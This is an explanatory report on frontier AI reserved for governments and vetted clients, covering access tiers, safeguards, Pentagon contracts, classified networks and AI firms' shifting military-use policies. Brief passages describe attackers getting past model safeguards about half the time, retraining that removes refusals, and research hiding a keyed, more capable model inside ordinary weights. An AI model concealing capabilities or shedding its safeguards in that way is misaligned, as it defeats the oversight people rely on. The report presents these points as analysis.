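# Government-only and restricted-client access to frontier AI

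## What does it mean to reserve an AI capability for a government or a chosen client?

An artificial intelligence company may offer one version of a model to any paying customer, another to the armed forces, and another to a short list of firms whose identity and purposes it has checked. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to run their AI on its classified networks, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The following month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a model named Fable 5 to the general public. The company offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers under the name Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

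Reserving an AI capability means enabling a chosen user to do something with AI that other people cannot. Sometimes the developer chooses the user, and sometimes the state does.

The usual argument for reserving a capability is that wider access would be dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy proposal, says that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the narrower and more conditional access to it should be. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, would go only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full logging. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, notes that a model which finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and recommends that developers favour the defenders. It also warns against withholding such a model from everyone, because attackers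 may steal a model, build their own or use a slightly weaker one that is freely available, and defenders would then have nothing to match it. Governments also have a secrecy reason, since they want to use AI on information that they cannot allow onto the public internet.

### How a closed model reaches its users

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research on general-purpose AI, describes the stages in which developers build these models. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They then run the data through a network of simple processing units and adjust the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network gets something wrong. These connection strengths, called weights, are the learned numbers that make up the model. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised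 chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been taught how to respond to users. The developer then trains it further. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly. At this stage the model also learns to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may well still hold the explanation in its weights, and more training can bring it out again.

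Next the developer adds other software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. The most relevant filters here are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) shows that classifiers can block questions the model itself would answer. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6 per cent of users' chemistry questions, and classifiers blocked a further 3.4 per cent that the model had been willing to answer. The researchers treated the extra blocks as false alarms, which stop people with honest questions from getting answers. A developer could spare a trusted chemist these false alarms by switching off the classifiers and leaving the model unchanged.

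Developers layer refusals, classifiers and account checks because each of these safeguards sometimes fails, and they watch for misuse after release. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts. Safeguards therefore make a capability harder to reach without removing it.

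The last step is to let people use the model, and who controls that depends mostly on who holds the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall a copy once others have downloaded it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can only send requests over a network and get answers back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several grades of "closed", from models that no outsider can use, to models available only inside a single app, to models that customers can call from their own software or even pay to have further trained.

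With a closed model, the developer can treat customers differently at every stage. It can include virology papers in the training data for one model but not another, train in more or fewer refusals, and switch classifiers on or off by account. *Asymmetry by Design* adds simpler controls, such as limits on how many requests a customer may send, how much text the model can take in at once, whether it may use a command line, and how much computing power it may spend on an answer. Recent models solve harder problems when they can work for longer, so limiting their computing power also partly limits what they can do.

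### Five differences between the privileged user and the public

One difference is in the **rules of use**. Developers publish policies that forbid certain uses, but a contract can set other terms. Suppose a developer's public terms forbid tracking named people, but its contract with a police force permits it under a warrant. An officer and an ordinary subscriber could type the same request and get the same answer, but only the subscriber would risk losing their account.

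The **safeguards** may also differ, so that privileged users get different behaviour from a model with the same knowledge. For example, an electricity company might ask a model to write working attack code against a flaw in the company's own control software, so that its engineers can test a repair. The public version would decline, or a classifier would block the answer, while the version for vetted utilities would write the code.

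Refusals come from training, so a developer that retrains a model to refuse less has changed its weights. It can also reduce refusals without retraining, by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In either case, if the model refuses less but has gained no new ability, the change counts as a difference in safeguards.

The difference can also be in **the model itself**. Suppose a navy pays a developer to train a model further on thirty years of sonar recordings, and the new weights can identify a submarine by its propeller noise. Users of the public model cannot get this ability through clever prompting, because that model never learned it. A developer might also keep its largest model for one client, or give a client a narrower model. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers train smaller models to copy a large one at defensive security work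 and little else.

As a rule, two users with identical weights have identical models, but there may be exceptions. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, trained small language models with a second arrangement hidden inside them. A secret key lists which of the model's parts to swap with one another, about 5 per cent of the total. The model runs normally until someone applies the key, which reorders the same weights into a model that can do more. In one test, the researchers taught the keyed arrangement 400 made-up biographies. It recalled them perfectly, while the public arrangement scored zero throughout. The models had at most 650 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers used harmless stand-ins because models of that size have no dangerous abilities to hide. They describe the present practice of running separate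 versions for separate users as cruder. Still, the result means that an outsider with a complete copy of a model's weights could, in principle, fail to find what somebody else can do with them.

The reserved part can also be the **data and tools** around the model. A customs service might connect a model that anyone can rent to confidential cargo declarations and ask which shipments look falsely described. The public could not get a useful answer from the same model without those declarations. The effect of such additions is easy to underrate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems' discoveries of new algorithms often owe less to the raw power of the newest models than to good integration with other software. A larger allowance of computing power also belongs in this category, because the developer supplies it alongside the model.

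The last difference is **timing**. If a finance ministry gets a model in March and the public gets it in September, the ministry is ahead for six months. The developer's own staff are usually further ahead, because companies can use models internally before selling them. A government's copy may also fall months behind the public version if it runs on an isolated network and updates have to pass extra checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, which gives a rough idea of how long a lead in general ability lasts. That estimate rests on standard tests and is weak evidence about any one specialised skill.

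It is useful to distinguish these differences because they can combine. For example, an intelligence agency that wants to break into a foreign shipyard's computers might use exactly the same weights as the public. But its contract permits offensive work, and the developer has turned off the classifiers that would normally interfere and instructed the model to help. The agency has also given the model a map of the shipyard's network and a list of passwords, both of which its officers obtained in secret. It can now do something that no public user can.

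This government has the same AI model as the public, but it has an AI capability that the public lacks. People who argue about secret government AI often talk past each other on this point. One side denies that a secret, better model exists, while the other insists that the state can do things with AI that citizens cannot. In a case like the shipyard, both would be right.

The parts of the agency's advantage also differ in how they can be lost. A skilled member of the public might find prompts that get around the ordinary model's refusals, or retrain a model with published weights to stop refusing. But no prompt can get a model to produce passwords it was never given. If the agency had instead received a model six months early, its advantage would have ended on the day of the public release.

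### Classified networks and Impact Levels

The United States grades classified information as confidential, secret or top secret, by the harm its disclosure would do, and keeps it on networks with no open connection to the public internet. DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, defines four Impact Levels for cloud services that hold Pentagon data in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 2 covers public or low-sensitivity data, which users reach over the internet. Levels 4 and 5 cover more sensitive unclassified information. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret, which users reach through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, or other approved circuits.

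A Level 6 service must run on equipment entirely separate from the provider's other equipment, and a company may offer it only under a contract with a federal department or agency. DISA therefore does not consider it "commercially available", but expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells commercially. The level specifies where a service runs and who may access it, not whether its AI model is more capable than the public one.

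News reports also mention Impact Level 7. DISA's guide has no such level and leaves anything classified above secret to other policies. An older edition had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", which DISA deleted "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and the Pentagon used it when it announced the May 2026 agreements.

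### Two questions

The first thing to settle is whether any of these arrangements creates a capability that stays out of public reach, which depends on which of the five differences is involved. A contract clause by itself does not create such a capability, and a lead in time creates one only temporarily. Different weights or secret data could create one that lasts. Showing this for weights requires comparing the models on the same tasks, while showing it for data requires some knowledge of what the agency has connected.

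Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a capability has been reserved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most of the leading models, and least of all about the systems that companies use only internally. Classification adds to this commercial secrecy. When the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, it did not specify when the models would be available on the classified networks or how much, if anything, it was paying the companies, according to Breaking Defense.

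## How did AI developers come to work for the military?

At the start of 2024, several leading AI developers had published rules that kept their models out of much military work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned "military and warfare" uses. Meta had a similar ban for its Llama models, and Google had promised not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025 all three had dropped or loosened these rules, and Anthropic had loosened its own for selected government agencies.

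AI developers allowed military use of their models in different ways. OpenAI and Google deleted a prohibition, so the change applied to every customer. Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into its contracts with particular agencies. Meta also kept its ban but exempted the US government and its contractors, then extended the exemption to four allied countries.

### Google's pledge of 2018

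Google's promise was the oldest of these rules, and it resulted from a staff protest. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The protesters wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that Google chose not to renew the contract, and that investors and executives in defence technology still describe the protest as a turning point.

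That June, Google published AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights.

In the same post Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, so it was not ruling out military customers. The clause on overall harm let the company proceed with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, though the clause on weapons had no such exception. By 2024 the list in Google's *AI Principles* ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

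### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had removed the military example. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and listed "develop or use weapons" as an example.

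OpenAI hadn't announced the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that day's edit as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The deletion was easy to miss, even for people who follow such documents closely. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) reviewed the rewrite for an archive that tracks companies' terms and described the general prohibitions as the existing ones, rephrased with added examples.

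Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company had made the edit because it wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. He later added that OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national-security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it planned to create with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects. The second explanation is more informative because in it OpenAI conceded that the edit changed which customers it could serve.

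OpenAI still forbade anyone, including militaries, to use its models to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property, and its statement also ruled out communications surveillance. Militaries could still use the models for many other tasks, such as writing code or processing supply orders. The Intercept found customised versions of ChatGPT that suggested US military staff were already using it for paperwork. The old ban may have had little effect, since OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

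The critics The Intercept consulted objected mainly to what the new wording left out. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, pointed out that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful, so a policy based on legal compliance permits much that the old one had prohibited. She also expected language models' errors and biases to make military operations less precise and to harm civilians. Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, had partly shared this concern in November 2023, when she said that most of the AI on offer was not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

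Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said that "military" covers more than "weapons", so OpenAI could now support the command systems around a weapon. She said it would be disingenuous for the company to do this and claim it was not involved in weapons. Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

OpenAI deleted a ban that applied to everyone and later adopted a system of individual permissions. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* barred national-security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 adds law enforcement to that clause. It also forbids the development, procurement or use of weapons, though OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to some of its rules case by case.

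### Anthropic exempts selected agencies

Anthropic had started by making contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". It described these exceptions on 26 June 2024 in a post titled *Expanding access to Claude for government*, which also announced that two of its commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud marketplace.

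The exceptions let these agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity, which the company hoped would leave time for diplomacy. The agencies still could not use Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model might be.

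Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) says the company decides on exceptions by considering whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. Its list of uses that remain forbidden includes domestic surveillance, which the 2024 post did not mention. Both lists only give examples, so Anthropic may have spelled out an existing rule rather than added one.

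Anthropic also sold both of the named models commercially, so these agencies differed from other customers in the rules of use. Anthropic publicly described the kind of work it might permit, but did not name the agencies.

### The White House memorandum and the first partnerships

On 24 October 2024 President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. His 2023 executive order on AI had required the nearly 40-page document, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Miller and Lennett's *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (2024) quotes one of its purposes, to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security. *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024),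 by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, summarises the memorandum's reasoning: the government had to work with industry at "responsible speed" or risk "losing ground to strategic competitors", while respecting privacy, civil liberties and human rights.

OpenAI called the memorandum an "important step forward" the same day, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. The company had an interest beyond any contracts, because the memorandum also supported a larger supply of chips, electricity and data centres, which OpenAI (2024) welcomed. OpenAI was already working with DARPA on defending networks and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience, and the US Agency for International Development was using ChatGPT to reduce paperwork.

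The memorandum encouraged a shift that was already under way. OpenAI had changed its policy nine months earlier and Anthropic four months earlier. A week before Biden issued the memorandum, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) had described OpenAI's efforts to win military customers. Still, three announcements followed within six weeks.

Meta's acceptable use policy forbade the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, as NDTV reported. On 4 November, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US agencies working on defence and national security, and the companies supporting them, could now use it. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Amazon. Meta is unlikely to have arranged all of these partnerships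 in the eleven days since the memorandum. A representative told Mobile World Live that the company was making the same offer to agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta kept the ban for all other users.

Meta's exemption worked differently from Anthropic's because Meta publishes Llama's weights, so a foreign army willing to ignore the licence faced no technical obstacle to using the model. The exemption gave the United States and its allies legal permission, which matters to a contractor like Lockheed Martin that cannot openly build a product in breach of a licence.

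Some of the partners' projects, however, involved more than permission to use Llama. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, a task that any airline might want done. Scale AI, a company that prepares data and models for other organisations, was training Llama further to help national-security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta had published the original weights, but Scale AI had no obligation to publish the new ones, so a publicly available model may become the basis for one that very few people can use.

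The same month, Anthropic arranged to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through government contractors that already knew how to meet security and procurement requirements, *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported. Its partners were Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services, and Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic later wrote in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* that agencies could reach Claude through secure systems they already had and keep control of their data.

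On 4 December, OpenAI formed its first partnership with an arms maker, joining Anduril, which builds drones and other military systems, to work on defences against hostile drones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the announcement by Anduril (2024) that the partnership would help ensure that his company's technology "protects U.S. military personnel". The companies promised "robust oversight". OpenAI's policy still forbade customers to develop or use weapons, and it is hard to separate software that tracks an incoming drone from the weapon that destroys it. Suchman had raised this difficulty in January.

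### Google removes its list

Tiku and De Vynck found that an archived copy of Google's principles from 30 January 2025 still listed the four applications that the company would not pursue. Google removed the whole list on 4 February.

The new version of Google's *AI Principles* has no clause on weapons or surveillance. Google instead commits to "appropriate human oversight" and to aligning its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The accompanying post, *Responsible AI*, says that Google will assess whether the benefits of a piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks", which is close to the wording of the old clause on overall harm. Google had previously ruled out weapons altogether, and now in effect applied to them the test it had used for risky technologies in general. The only outright prohibitions it mentioned were those in its product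 policies and terms of use, such as the ban on illegal uses.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken a promise and replaced it with vague language. A Google spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before Google's change. The new administration may have affected Google's timing, but it cannot explain the wider shift toward military work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made that shift while Biden was president.

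### Why the companies changed their minds

Clegg's most developed reason was **competition with China**. He expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with the Linux operating system, whether or not the United States took part. China was investing heavily in its own open models, so he wanted American ones to spread first. This is a good argument for spreading Llama as widely as possible, but a weaker one for lifting the ban on using it for warfare, except that armed forces and their contractors are large and influential users.

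Google's post relies more on the belief that **democracies should lead** in AI, and that companies that share their values should help protect them. OpenAI has made a similar case, presenting American "democratic AI" as an alternative to systems that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. But a company can believe this and still refuse to build weapons. Google's 2018 principles already let it help the US military in many other ways. To justify removing the weapons clause, it would have to argue that democracies need its AI in weapons too, which it did not do in the post.

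Another worry is that a democratic government might misuse the AI it buys. OpenAI conceded this in its July 2026 principles for national-security partnerships, writing that giving powerful AI to any government "risks concentrating power". It still argued that democracies should not go without tools their adversaries have, and that its partnerships should also strengthen the institutions that oversee governments.

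None of the companies' announcements gives revenue as a reason, though The Intercept pointed out in January 2024 how lucrative Pentagon work could be. We can't tell from the documents how much revenue mattered, because a company could publish the same post whether it wanted the money or wanted to defend democracy. Google's remark that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones suggests a further motive. Once a company sells a general-purpose tool to almost everyone, a rule against one large class of customer becomes harder to define and more expensive to keep.

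By June 2025 OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, was working on projects with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

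## How does a frontier model reach a classified network, and what does the contract buy?

An analyst on a classified network can't open ChatGPT, because the network has no connection to the public internet. Someone has to bring in both the model and computers powerful enough to run it. The Pentagon and its suppliers have described only parts of this work, so any account of who ends up holding the model's weights is partly inference.

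### Bringing a model inside

The Pentagon first has to authorise the service for a given Impact Level, which does not require the developer to hand over the model's weights. Security testing slows authorisation even for unclassified work. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. Staff got it on 31 August, after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), though negotiations may have taken up some of those seven months. A developer can save time by going through an already approved cloud company. Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models had clearance at the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract in June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts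 for AI tools* (2025).

The model then needs machines to run on. For a Level 6 service, the cloud company has to install separate ones and can't use idle chips from its public business when demand rises. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to 'Support US Warfighters'* lists "air-gapped" systems, which have no link to outside networks, among those Google would supply, with authorisation for both secret and top-secret work. Anthropic had no cloud business and relied on partners. The developer still has the weights at this point, but another company may own the machines that will receive them.

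Next, the weights have to be copied into the closed network, because requests can't leave it. The Pentagon has not specified in its announcements who controls that copy. For a closed model, the cloud company most likely runs it as a managed service that doesn't let military users download the weights. Even then, the developer loses some of its usual control because it can't watch for misuse or adjust a classifier from its own offices. It has to rely on the cloud company or on staff with access to the network.

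If a model's weights are published, the Pentagon can keep its own copy. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called its use of open models "a new effort" when he discussed the May 2026 agreements. Copying the weights is quick whether or not they are published, but agreeing on what the government may do with the model can take much longer. Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on this in early 2026.

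Staff have to connect a model newly installed on a classified network to government data, and the condition of the data slows them down. The Pentagon's AI office works with 800 data sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), and the military's logistics agency is still trying to replace scattered records with a single authoritative source. Classification makes this harder. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes", as ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reported.

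A model can also produce something more sensitive than anything it read. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, and the military protects each of these properly. Someone asks the system which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days. The answer lists weaknesses that no single document contained, and somebody has to decide who may see it.

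Connecting data in this way doesn't change the model's weights, because the model reads the documents only when a user asks a question. Further training on secret data would produce new weights, which the developer could hardly use in a commercial product because someone might be able to recover some of the data from them. TechRepublic reported that Anthropic planned to work with Pentagon teams to "fine-tune outputs on department data", which could mean further training or something smaller, such as adjusting the model's instructions.

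The work also requires engineers with security clearances, since those without one can't look at a fault on a secret network. The engineers have to understand the unit's job too. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said in November 2026 that his team had built one tool in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, alongside the soldiers who would use it.

Finally, the copy goes out of date, and each update means bringing in new weights and checking them again. Replacing one company's model with another's can take even longer. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic at the end of February 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also said that one large system, Maven, had switched months earlier. The software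 around the model therefore probably accounts for more of the delay in the slowest cases than the model itself.

### What the 2025 agreements contain

The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are other transaction agreements, a US contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules. OpenAI got its agreement in June and the others got theirs in July. The companies' announcements gave few details of what they would build. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", meaning software that carries out a series of routine tasks with little supervision.

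The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

All four agreements also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to **exchange information**. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models perform, what people use them for and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon about adversaries' AI tactics and to run seminars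 on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

The test datasets may matter most for reserved capability, because a developer that knows which tasks the military cares about can train its models to do them better. It could put the improvement into its commercial models or keep it in a government version, and the published parts of the contracts do not settle which. The companies' forecasts also let Pentagon officials learn about a coming model before the public does, even if they can't use it yet.

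The companies also have to **forecast the risks** of future models. The reason given in the contracts is that developers can see the next wave of technology coming and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's change of policy in 2024, told The Intercept that asking companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. She said their forecasts so far had contained little evidence and tended to stress dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Developers do know their unreleased models better than anyone outside, but this also makes their forecasts difficult to check, so a buyer that relies on them needs its own tests.

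The Pentagon and the companies later amended the agreements to add new deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 extended its agreement to classified networks. It also lets OpenAI place engineers with military units to help government staff install and use the system. These units include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The Intercept also obtained a version of the contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said that version was a draft.

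The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for xAI and Google, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so OpenAI may not be the only company with an oversight clause.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers show developers to be far more involved in the Pentagon's AI work than people had understood. The contracts support her view, since they give the Pentagon access to the developers' engineers and forecasts and a say in how the next version develops, which customers who only rent a model do not usually get.

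### The ceiling and the money

News reports commonly call these $200 million contracts, as did the companies. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract to accelerate AI* (Kelly, 2025) gives that sum without qualification in its headline, but its text calls it a ceiling, which is the most the government can spend under an agreement. The sum the government has legally committed, or "obligated", is a better guide to what it has bought.

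The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists the three July agreements at $200 million each in its official notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 of each, or 1 per cent, at the time of award. The recipients were Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's contracting company, since the only other award announced that day was xAI's.

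OpenAI's agreement began with the same sum, $1,999,998. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, shows that the total had risen by one dollar by 31 March 2026. By then the agreement had been running for nine months and covered classified networks, and its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, also shows $1,999,998, but it dates from August 2025 and would not reflect anything the Pentagon added later.

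OpenAI's lesser-known deal with US Cyber Command committed more money. HigherGov lists a one-year agreement from October 2025 for "AI platform training", with its full value of $3.5 million obligated.

These figures don't measure the Pentagon's total spending on frontier AI. In July 2025 CDAO said it was also supplying models through an Army workspace run by the company Ask Sage, through the department's own data platforms and through a partnership with the agency that buys for the whole federal government. The Pentagon may pay for a model inside another company's software under that company's contract. According to the records, the four agreements initially bought prototypes, advice and a close working relationship for about $2 million each, and each allowed spending of up to a hundred times that amount.

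### The eight agreements of May 2026

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026, lists eight companies that would provide resources to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the department, the AI would help combine data, understand events and make decisions.

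The eight agreements are with companies that do different jobs, so they should not be counted as eight frontier models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop closed models, with SpaceX having acquired the Grok models through its merger with xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services that can host other companies' models. Nvidia is best known for its chips but has also released open models. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the agreements covered.

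Some of this was not new, since OpenAI had signed its amendment for classified networks in February and xAI had reached its own classified deal the same month. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the military was already using both companies' tools and that the agreements extended their use to everyday operations. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were under contract and others were still finalising details, so a company could be approved for a network without having a working model on it.

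In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia that had "yet to publicly release any AI model". She also asked for the selection criteria and for the contract terms of all eight companies, which she said the department had not given Congress. If Reflection had put a model on a classified network by then, the armed forces would have had a model that was unavailable to the public. But neither the announcement nor Warren's letter shows that Reflection had delivered anything, and the agreement may have concerned a model still in development.

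### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini and clearance for Impact Level 5, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Fortune (2026) cited earlier reporting that the launch had been hasty. The platform added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026.

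The Pentagon's user figures for GenAI.mil have grown quickly. Harper's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (2026) reported more than a million users by 9 February, and the department counted 1.3 million by the start of May. At the beginning of July, Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported nearly 1.7 million. MeriTalk reported over 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of more than 3 million.

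These are the department's own counts, and they include anyone who has used the platform, however briefly. In its May press release, the department also reported "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Even 99 million would be only 76 prompts per user, or about one every two days. Many people joined partway through, so their rate while they had access was somewhat higher, but the figures suggest that a typical user turned to the platform occasionally rather than all day.

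Officials have used the platform for ordinary office writing, such as drafting reports to Congress, as Hale described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). One official told Vincent that staff must now run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

Another official, who paid for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, which would let other software call the model, and the official could not use it inside an inbox or build agents with it. The complaint about agents seems to conflict with the department's claim in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Perhaps the official wanted agents that could act across several programs, while the department was counting simpler ones, or perhaps not everyone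 had the same features. The time comparison is one person's estimate, but this official had more capability for ordinary office work as a private customer than on government systems, so a government version is not necessarily better.

### Maven and other reported uses

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which Google left after its staff protested in 2018. Palantir now supplies the system, and the armed forces use it to combine information from many sources, including for targeting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office listed Maven among the platforms in which it was embedding general-purpose models. An officer could then query a model inside the system that already held the military data.

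There is good evidence that Claude was one of those models. Breaking Defense reported that it was running on classified networks within Palantir's Maven toolkit, and Michael confirmed the connection in September 2026 when he said all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and gave no measurements, so his remarks are better evidence of which models Maven was running than of how good each one was.

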